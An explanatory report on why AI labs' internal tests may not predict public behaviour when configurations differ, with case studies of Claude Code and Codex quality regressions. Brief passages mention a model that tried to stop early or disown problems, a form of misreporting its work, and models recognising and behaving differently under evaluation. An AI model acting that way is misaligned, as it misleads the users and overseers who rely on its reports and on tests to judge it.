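# Do a lab's internal tests predict how an AI model behaves in public when the two run in different configurations?

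## What a test result describes: a model, its configuration and its users

A large language model is a program that produces text by passing its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called AI labs. They sell access through products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they test each model internally before and after release. Their staff, hired specialists and automated software look for wrong answers, harmful behaviour and malfunctions. The labs use the results to help decide whether to release a model, and they publish some of those results.

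Users always interact with a model through a configuration, which is everything other than the trained weights that affects what the model does. It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. In many products it also includes a scaffold, which is software that calls the model, often repeatedly, and passes its output to tools, such as a web browser, or to further calls. Permissions determine what the model can reach or change, such as files, accounts or the internet. Safeguards are filters and monitors outside the model that block or flag some requests and outputs. The configuration also includes the servers, because their hardware and serving software can alter the model's answers.

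A lab can change any of these without retraining the model, and its staff often run a different configuration from the public's. If the product is software, staff may use an internal build while customers get a public one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), for example, traces complaints about its coding assistant partly to a bug in resumed sessions. Code review, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product did not catch the bug.

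A failure rate measured inside a lab describes one model, in one configuration, used by one group of people. The public may see a different rate. To predict whether they will, researchers mostly need to find out which differences between lab testing and public use affect the rate.

### How a lab tests a model around release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a ChatGPT update went through that spring. (Sycophancy is a model's habit of flattering its user and agreeing too readily.) The list is a convenient guide to how labs test models, and each check differs from public use in its own way.

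Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test prompts, scored without live users. OpenAI's cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The test software may send these prompts straight to the model, without the product's system prompt, memory of earlier conversations or tools. *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators to record how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, how much reasoning effort it spends, which company serves it and whether its safeguards are on. The guide was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. Two companies can serve the same model weights with materially different capabilities, for instance because one limits the length of text the model can take in or stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Even with the randomness setting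 at zero, answers vary from run to run, partly because servers process requests in batches.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, to find weaknesses. OpenAI uses both its own staff and outsiders to red-team its most advanced models and risky new products. Red-teamers often deliberately test a different configuration from the public one, because a filter that blocks a dangerous answer also hides whether the model could have given it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI that the European Commission publishes, says evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. It also asks labs to match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. A lab can need both kinds of test, because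 a test without safeguards measures what a determined attacker might extract if the safeguards failed, and a test in the expected setting measures what customers will encounter. It is a mistake to use a result from one to answer the question the other was designed for.

Labs also learn about a model by having staff use it. At OpenAI, experts spend a good deal of time talking to each new model before launch, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". In dogfooding, a company's staff use its own product in their daily work, partly to find faults. Their tasks are real, which no set of test prompts can quite match. But the internal build may contain unreleased features, staff accounts may have wider permissions, and staff traffic may pass through servers running experiments that customers never encounter, as Anthropic found when it tried to reproduce its bug. Staff also differ from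 typical customers: they know what the product is for and how to work around its quirks, and many of them write software for a living.

In an A/B test, a lab gives a random share of real users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. By this point the configuration is close to the one the public will get, and the testers are ordinary users. An A/B test can miss faults that users do not react to or that take longer than the test to appear.

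In a staged rollout, the lab extends the new version to a growing share of customers while it monitors the live service and its real traffic. Anthropic has promised "soak periods" for changes that might make its models less capable, so that a change runs for a while before the company relies on it. OpenAI has planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers before some launches, though such volunteers are not a random sample of the public. A lab can still change the configuration after full release, for example by rewriting a system prompt overnight.

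Over these stages, the configuration and the users both tend to become more like those in public use. But the more realistic tests come later, and by the time of the most realistic ones, the public is already exposed to the model's faults.

### External validity and distribution shift

This is a problem of external validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines as whether results from test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* says a test has external validity if its results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". It says one way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from the real one.

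*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts an older definition from social science, under which a result generalizes if it holds across variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. It warns that results from a study of one model version, on a narrow task, with participants who know AI well, may not apply to other models, tasks or users. The concern about participants is relevant to tests on a lab's own staff, who are presumably among the most AI-literate people available.

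Distribution shift is a common reason that test results don't apply outside the test. A distribution here is the mix of cases a system handles and how often each kind occurs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes two kinds of shift: the mix of inputs changes, or the same inputs come to have different outcomes.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a simple statistical model that predicts from demographic facts whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy might have fallen because Maryland has more people of the sort whose employment the model already predicted less accurately, in which case the developer can re-weight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland's population and refit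 the model. Or people with the same demographics might have different chances of employment in the two states, and then the developer may need new data from Maryland. Maryland might also have groups so rare in West Virginia that the original data contain almost nothing about them.

For an AI product, the equivalent of a "kind of person" is a "kind of session". If the public has more of the difficult sessions than staff do, the mix has changed. If the same kind of session goes wrong more often for the public, the link between input and outcome has changed, and a different configuration is an obvious possible cause. The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because the employment model stayed the same while conditions around it differed, whereas a lab that runs two builds has changed the system itself.

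A test can also differ from real use by being recognisable as a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that behaviour may change when something in the input reveals the test. A model may recognise a test even if it never says so.

Several authors conclude that a test result is incomplete without a statement of where it applies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) borrows the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers gather evidence for particular roads, weather and traffic, and need more before they extend their claims to other conditions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends that researchers state which deployed configurations their evidence covers. It also reports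 an experiment that kept each model's weights fixed and varied the scaffold. One scaffold raised Claude's score on one measure to the top of the scale but had no detectable effect on the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the sample was small enough to have missed a modest effect. Even so, a lab that has measured a scaffold's effect on one model should be wary of assuming the same effect on another.

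### Splitting the gap in two

Write R(k, P) for the failure rate of configuration k under usage P, where usage means the mix of sessions that a group of people produces. If sessions fall into types, R(k, P) is the failure rate of each type in configuration k, multiplied by that type's share of usage P and added up. The lab observes R(internal, internal), which is the rate for staff on their own configuration. Customers experience R(public, public). The gap between them splits like this:

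R(public, public) − R(internal, internal) = configuration effect + usage effect

configuration effect = R(public, internal) − R(internal, internal)

usage effect = R(public, public) − R(public, internal)

The middle quantity, R(public, internal), is the failure rate staff would see if they did their usual work on the public configuration. The configuration effect is the part of the gap that comes from running a different configuration, and the usage effect is the part that comes from people using the system differently.

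Demographers have long done this kind of calculation. Two countries can have different death rates because one has an older population, or because people of the same age die at different rates. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) trace the standard method for separating these two causes to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa.

In an invented example, a coding assistant has an internal build and a public build. Fresh sessions fail 1% of the time in both. Sessions that a user leaves and later resumes fail 2% of the time in the internal build and 20% in the public one, because the public build has a bug. Staff resume 5% of their sessions, and the public resumes 30%.

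The staff's failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% = 1.05%. The public's is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%, more than six times as high. The other two combinations follow in the same way:

| | Staff usage (5% resumed) | Public usage (30% resumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal build | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Public build | 1.95% | 6.7% |

Suppose the lab moves its staff to the public build and their rate rises only to 1.95%. By the formula above, the configuration effect is 0.90 percentage points and the usage effect is 4.75, so usage looks like the main cause.

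If the changes are made in the other order, the public first gets the internal build, and its rate is 1.3%, 0.25 points above the staff's. Switching the public to its own build then raises the rate by 5.40 points. The total is still 5.65 points, but in this order nearly all of it is attributed to the configuration.

Both calculations are correct. The bug exists only in the public build and appears only in resumed sessions, so most of the harm occurs only when build and usage both differ. Kitagawa also had a version with a separate term for this interaction. In the example, the build alone accounts for 0.90 points, usage alone for 0.25, and the interaction for the remaining 4.50. The interaction term is the 25-point increase in the share of resumed sessions multiplied by the 18-point increase in their failure rate.

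The interaction can also be split between configuration and usage. Averaging over the two orders in which they could change gives 3.15 points to configuration and 2.50 to usage. Kitagawa's two-part method, which averages the two groups' weights, gives the same figures. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) handles larger numbers of changes with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could occur. This is a fair way to divide the difference in failure rates, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, because neither group's failure rate would change by 3.15 points if it switched builds. The staff's rate would change by 0.90 points and the public's by 5.40.

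Whether a lab would have caught the bug by having staff use the public build depends on how failures change when staff switch builds but keep their habits. In 3,000 staff sessions, the switch would raise the number of failures from about 32 to about 59. A lab that counted every failure would probably notice the increase, but one that relied on complaints in the office might not. The bug would be hard to miss if the lab sorted sessions by type, because failures in the 150 resumed sessions would rise from 3 to about 30.

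Such splits can come from real data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues divided the error in OpenAI's forecasts of public behaviour along similar lines. They found that a mismatched test environment was the main source of the largest errors.

Usage can change with the configuration, but the formula treats it as fixed. Customers who learn that resumed sessions go wrong will stop resuming them. Resumed sessions then fall below 30% of public use, and the measured failure rate improves even though the bug hasn't been fixed.

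### Why re-weighting cannot find the public build's bug

A lab that knows how its customers behave might leave its staff on the internal build and try to correct the results afterwards. In the example, it would give each resumed staff session six times its original weight, which raises the resumed sessions' share of the total from 5% to 30%, and reduce the weight of fresh sessions so that they make up the other 70%. The corrected estimate is 1.3%.

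That answer is correct for the internal build, but it cannot predict 6.7%. The staff data contain only failure rates of 1% and 2%, and no weighted average of the two can exceed 2%. The 20% rate occurs only in the public build, where the lab has not measured it.

Cai and colleagues say that re-weighting can help when the mix of cases has changed moderately, but that new data from the target setting may be needed when the same case leads to a different outcome. They add that one can compare outcomes only on cases that both settings share. If staff never resumed a session, there would be no resumed sessions to re-weight. If they resumed very few, those few would account for 30% of the estimate and make it noisy.

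The public mix is an estimate, usually based on past traffic. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes that conversation history alone is not enough to identify what will determine users' later inputs, so even a lab with perfect records of last month's traffic has to make an assumption about next month's.

In this case, the missing number would take little testing to get, provided someone thought to resume a session. If 20% of resumed sessions fail, running 20 of them on the public build would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one failure.

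### The arithmetic of rare failures

Many failures that worry labs are far rarer than one in five. Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction r of sessions, independently from one to the next. Each session passes without it with probability 1 − r, so n sessions all pass with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions on average, a staff test of 3,000 sessions has about a 26% chance of including it at least once. A million public sessions will contain about 100 such failures. Staff can therefore miss a failure that the public encounters even when both groups use the same configuration in the same way, so a failure seen only in public is not, on its own, evidence that the two groups ran different systems.

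The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n after n sessions. For 3,000 sessions, the bound is one in 1,000, which is ten times the true rate in the example and would allow about 1,000 failures in a million public sessions. The lab would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once.

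The bound is looser for anything that staff seldom do. If 5% of the 3,000 sessions are resumed, that is only 150 sessions, and seeing no failures in them gives an upper bound of 2% on their failure rate. If the public resumes 30% of a million sessions, a 2% rate could mean up to 6,000 failures. It is also optimistic to assume that the sessions are independent, because fifty engineers who each run sixty sessions on much the same codebase provide less information than 3,000 strangers would.

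More staff sessions tighten the bound only on R(internal, internal). Even a million clean sessions on the internal build would not establish how the public build behaves.

Even a large test can miss a rare failure. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million; by the formula, the chance is just under 10%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. The method estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be well above zero even when the behaviour has not yet appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and used the pattern to forecast failures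 at up to 1,000 times the volume they had tested. But the method extrapolates only to a larger number of queries, so a lab that wants a forecast for the public's configuration still has to estimate the probabilities in that configuration.

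## Claude in 2025 and 2026: staff builds and servers that differed from the public's

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is a scaffold that lets the Claude models read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In March and April 2026, many customers complained that it had got worse. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the product. None of the changes involved the model weights or the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models.

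Each change affected different sessions at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic began investigating them in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The failure to reproduce the faults internally may help explain that response, since it gave Anthropic a reason to doubt complaints that were correct.

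### Less reasoning by default

Claude Code has an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users then waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic tested medium effort and found that the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, without the occasional very long waits. On March 4 it made medium the default and told users in a dialog box.

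Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 Anthropic changed it back to high, and in its April 23 explanation it called the March decision "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic's tests detected the loss of quality from one of the three Claude Code faults, and the company judged it acceptable in exchange for speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) is therefore wrong about that fault when it concludes that internal evaluations and dogfooding missed all three, partly because staff ran different builds.

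The judgement could have been wrong because a small drop in the average can include a large drop for some users. Suppose medium effort does as well as high on 90% of tasks and 20 percentage points worse on the hardest 10%. The average falls by only 2 points, but a customer who works entirely on hard problems sees a drop of 20. The Hacker News discussion of the complaints offers anecdotal support: several developers who split their work into small, well-specified tasks said they had noticed no decline. If that was the pattern, the test result and the complaints differed mostly because of what people used the model for.

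Most users stayed on medium, but this was weak evidence that they preferred it, because people often leave a default alone whether or not it suits them. A test that counted only how many users switched back would have made the change look popular.

The lower default also lasted longer for some customers than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic dated the end of all three faults to version 2.1.116, on April 20. The April 7 entry in its *Changelog* (2026) records the return of high effort for business plans and for customers who pay through the API or a cloud provider, but it doesn't list individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. They got high effort back on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only in version 2.1.117, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, NewReleases' copy of the release notes.

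Many users suspected that the real motive for the effort change was a shortage of computing power. A week before the full explanation, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged the change but denied that it was linked to a shortage. Whatever the motive, the company's tests had given it a roughly accurate warning.

### A caching bug that two other changes masked

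Claude Code resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message. This normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which records why it made each edit. To avoid reprocessing everything each time, Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy and discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user returns after more than an hour, the servers therefore have to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained, in a comment that InfoQ summarises, that in an extreme case this could mean processing 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and using a significant part of the user's allowance.

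On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to make these returns cheaper. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then keep all new reasoning. Because of a bug, it instead cleared reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost.

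The model kept working with less and less record of its reasoning. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated clearing also stopped later requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, unit tests (of small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (of the whole program), automated verification and staff's own use of the product. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause and released a fix on April 10.

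The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an automated test that opens a fresh session and finishes in minutes would not trigger it. Anthropic was also running a staff-only experiment with message queuing on its servers, which made the bug hard to reproduce even for staff who returned to old sessions. The company does not explain how the experiment and the bug interacted. If the experiment suppressed the bug, staff and customers could have resumed a session in the same way and gotten different results because their configurations differed.

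Engineers also tested external builds but missed the bug, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, where a programmer types to Claude Code in a terminal. Read literally, this means that most customers who worked in a terminal didn't encounter the bug either. Those who did must have had a less common combination of settings or used another product built on the same code. Anthropic lists two such products, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building other agents) and Claude Cowork, among those affected by the three changes.

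The public build therefore ran in several configurations, and testing only the most common one was not enough. In the previous section's invented example, 20% of resumed sessions failed in the public build, so a test of 20 resumed sessions had about a 99% chance of exposing the bug. If a display change suppressed the bug in nine sessions out of ten, the failure rate would fall to 2%, and the same test would have only about a one-in-three chance of exposing it. Anthropic has published no real figure for either rate. The tester would also have to recognise the fault, which made the assistant forgetful but produced no error message.

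Some customers worked mainly in idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The day after the explanation came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he had 11 such sessions open, had recently closed dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. The Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB also described leaving sessions for hours or days and relying on them to resume with full context. Two heavy users don't show how common this was. But Cherny replied to 6keZbCECT2uB that Anthropic had changed these sessions because they led to outsized token costs, so the company already knew that they made up a substantial part of some people's usage.

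Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but a test on one known bug does not show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code. Opus 4.7 also did not reach the public until April 16, three weeks after the bug did.

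### A line in the system prompt that cost 3%

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic looked for ways to shorten its output before release. One was a new line in Claude Code's system prompt with the instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. The line went out with Opus 4.7 on April 16 and also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

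While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, which meant removing lines from the system prompt to measure how each affected the model's scores. It used a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. On one of them, the line setting length limits lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks without the line and 67% with it. A tester would need roughly 1,900 attempts under each prompt for the difference to reach two standard errors, or fewer if both prompts were given the same tasks. A programmer who used the tool all day would see about one extra failure in every 33 tasks, on top of the ten or so that would occur without the line.

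Running many evaluations on many lines creates the opposite danger, that some combination will show a drop by luck. Anthropic has not published the number of comparisons or the margin of error. Two models showed the same drop, which makes luck less likely but still possible enough to matter, and removing a line takes little effort.

Removing lines one at a time can also miss the cause of a fault. If either of two lines is enough to cause it, the fault remains when only one is removed, so both look harmless. Interactions between prompt changes seem to have mattered here, since Anthropic says the length limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

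Staff had used the limits alongside a different set of instructions. The evidence is Claude Code's source code, which Anthropic accidentally published on March 31 through what it called a packaging error, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), a programmer's tour of the leaked files, describes two versions of the system prompt, one for Anthropic employees and one for the public. The employee version already contained the limits of 25 and 100 words, more than two weeks before customers got them. The public version had only general instructions to be concise.

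The staff build also instructed the model to report failed tests honestly, to check that its work ran before calling it complete, and to mention bugs it noticed near the code it was working on. For larger jobs, the staff build started a second agent told to try to break the first one's work. The first agent could not overrule a failing verdict and had to fix the problem.

So staff probably tried the length limits with the second agent checking the model's work, a check that customers lacked. If terse working notes led the model into a mistake, the second agent could have caught it before anyone saw the result. This could be one reason weeks of internal use raised no concerns. It is an inference from the late-March code, and Anthropic may have changed either build before April 16. The company mentions only the narrower set of evaluations.

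The saving may also have been small. In *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, Medina (2026) reports from the same leak that numeric length limits cut output in internal builds by about 1.2%.

InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that verbosity instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are general style advice rather than the numeric limits, so they don't contradict Anthropic. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ had a better objection, that Anthropic had published benchmark scores obtained with an older system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling users. The published scores were therefore for a configuration that customers no longer had.

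### An outside audit of 6,852 session files

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. In early April an audit appeared on Claude Code's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to her. The full text also appears under the name benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude wrote it from "my extensive data". The audit covers logs from one developer, apparently a colleague or collaborator of Laurenzo's, from January 30 to April 1. They comprise 6,852 session files, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

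Its most useful measure is how many files the model read for each edit it made. A careful programmer looks at the surrounding code before changing it, and the audit found that the model did this less and less. In the period up to February 12, it made 6% of its edits to files it had not recently read. By mid-March the figure was 34%. The weekly ratios can be set beside the dates of Anthropic's changes:

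| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change to Claude Code that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model begins to set its own reasoning length |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered to medium |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Caching bug introduced |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

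The three causes Anthropic gave explain only the later and smaller part of the decline in reading. Most of the fall came before March 4, when the first of the three changes took effect. The caching bug overlaps with only the last week of the audit's logs, and the length limits arrived two weeks after the logs end. These dates don't support InfoQ's statement that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with the three causes. Anthropic's account does support the audit's general claims that Claude Code had got worse and that less reasoning was part of the cause.

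The audit instead attributes the drop in quality to Claude Code hiding the model's reasoning from users, which began in early March, and claims that the two coincided. Boris Cherny (2026) replied on Hacker News that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. He suggested that Claude, when it analysed the logs, may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

That objection doesn't refute the audit's estimate that reasoning had already shrunk by about 67% in late February, before any of it was hidden. The audit inferred reasoning length from a signature attached to each block, which closely tracked the true length wherever both were available. Cherny pointed to two changes to explain this earlier decline. The lower default effort came too late to explain February. The other change was adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model sets how long it reasons at each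 turn. It arrived with Opus 4.6 and became the default on February 9.

Cherny later read five transcripts that another user had submitted. All of them used high effort, so the default effort setting could not have been the cause. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a programming interface, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the data pointed to adaptive thinking and that his team was investigating. Anthropic's explanation of April 23 does not mention adaptive thinking. Five transcripts are too few to establish a general cause, but they suggest that Anthropic's list of three causes may be incomplete.

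The audit has weaknesses. The developer ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February, then more than five, and sometimes more than ten, across ten projects in March. The mix of work changed at the same time as the product, and the logs can't separate the effects of the two. The early weeks also include the switch to Opus 4.6, so the weights may have changed as well.

After the model tried to stop early or disown problems, the developer wrote a script to catch this behavior. The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but that comparison is close to meaningless because the script probably wasn't running in February.

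The audit also tests whether Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. After March 8, estimated reasoning was shorter outside US working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected. The audit still argues that rationing occurred, citing low points at 5pm and 7pm Pacific time. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, and hourly averages from one developer's changing workload are weak evidence against that denial.

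### What the exact public build would have caught

Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use "the exact public build of Claude Code" instead of the version for testing new features. OpenAI decided to move all of its staff to the public setup of its coding tool, Codex. Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, continue running ablations, and improve its automated code review. Any change that might trade intelligence for something else would get a soak period and a gradual rollout.

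Testing the public build would have added little in the case of the effort setting, because Anthropic already had the relevant measurement and weighed it badly. A gradual rollout would have helped more, provided the company asked the first customers about the quality of the work and didn't just count how many changed the setting back.

Staff using the public build would probably have missed the effect of the length limits too. They would have tested the limits more fairly, without the second agent and the extra instructions, but hardly anyone notices a 3% drop in ordinary work. The broader evaluations did detect the drop, and Anthropic could have run them before April 16.

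The promise might have made the difference only for the caching bug, and even there it leaves gaps. The message-queuing experiment ran on the servers, so an employee could install exactly the same software as a customer and still have their messages pass through the experiment, unless Anthropic also excluded that employee's account. The display change also suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions of the external build. To find the bug reliably, testers needed to run the public software on the public servers, in several products and display settings, and leave sessions idle for more than an hour. A written test that did this deliberately would have taken less effort than waiting for enough employees to do it by chance.

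### August and September 2025: the same models on different servers

Seven months earlier, customers had made similar complaints about Claude's answers, and the cause was in the servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how the company runs each model on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use the models through Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality across all of these, but in August three bugs caused the quality to differ.

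| Fault | When | Models affected | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From August 5; fix deployed September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Faulty token selection | From August 25 or 26; rolled back September 4 to 12 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

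The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take a million tokens of input. These servers gave worse answers to short requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers misrouted many more requests, and the worst hour came two days later. The share of requests affected varied widely with where customers bought the model, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

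Although only a small share of requests went to the wrong kind of server, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent there. Routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. A few users therefore got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Sticky routing, which keeps each conversation on the server it first reaches, also weakens a test. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a test of 500 requests has about a 98% chance of including at least one misrouted request. If the same 500 requests belong to five long conversations, only the five initial routings are independent, and the probability drops to about 4%. A test that engineers send directly to a chosen server cannot detect a routing error.

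A misconfiguration of Anthropic's TPU servers caused the corrupted output. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one at random. The mistake occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The mistake did not affect customers of the cloud services.

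The token-selection bug had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers found that Anthropic's TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero, and they added a workaround. Before drawing a token, the software discards the very unlikely ones, which requires finding the most probable. A large model is spread over many chips, so the ranking has to match across them. The token was dropped because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, which could put different tokens first.

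In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the disagreement and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. For some models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The behaviour also changed depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

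This makes the load on a server part of the configuration. A test on a lightly loaded server may run at batch sizes that never trigger the bug, even though the same software fails at busy times. Anthropic does not say whether this happened in its own tests. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, and it rolled back the change for that model as a precaution.

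Anthropic had checked its updates with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and releases to small "canary" groups. It says the evaluations missed the damage for two reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores the finished answer can mark it correct despite a bad token. The evaluations were also noisy. At the initial rate of 0.8%, the routing error would have lowered an average score by less than one point even if every misrouted request had failed. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions that a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by more than that.

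Anthropic has since built evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its serving software, and tests that look for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously "on true production systems". This is the right remedy for the routing error, as long as the tests enter the system the same way customers' requests do and start many separate conversations. It would not have helped with the Claude Code faults of 2026, which were in the product that calls the servers. When complaints came in that spring, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers were working properly.

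Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis in 2025. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at customers' conversations, especially those customers have not reported as feedback. The rules protect users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The engineers had to work from public complaints and whatever customers chose to send. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

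The same limits made user reports important in 2026. Cherny could examine the five transcripts with missing reasoning because a customer had submitted them and posted their identifiers, and Anthropic credits people who sent feedback or published reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Such reports depend on customers noticing a fault and describing it. InfoQ quotes one who said that a drop in quality is obvious when a person is watching, but that in an automated pipeline nobody sees it until several tasks later. Engineers can presumably inspect staff sessions more easily, but in the case of the caching bug, the message-queuing experiment had altered those sessions.

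## OpenAI Codex: staff on the public setup who still use it differently

Codex is OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. Programmers can use it in a terminal through the Codex CLI. OpenAI announced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 adapted for Codex, on September 15, 2025 (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*). Around that time, more and more users complained publicly that Codex was performing worse.

In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the rest of OpenAI's Codex team write that neither their own use of the product nor their main metrics gave immediate evidence of a decline. They still assigned some of their best engineers to investigate users' complaints, and published their findings on October 31.

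### The October 2025 investigation

A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that every employee, including those outside the Codex team, would use "the exact same setup as all of our external traffic". Anthropic promised something similar the following April, but OpenAI's requirement would last only until the company considered the investigation resolved.

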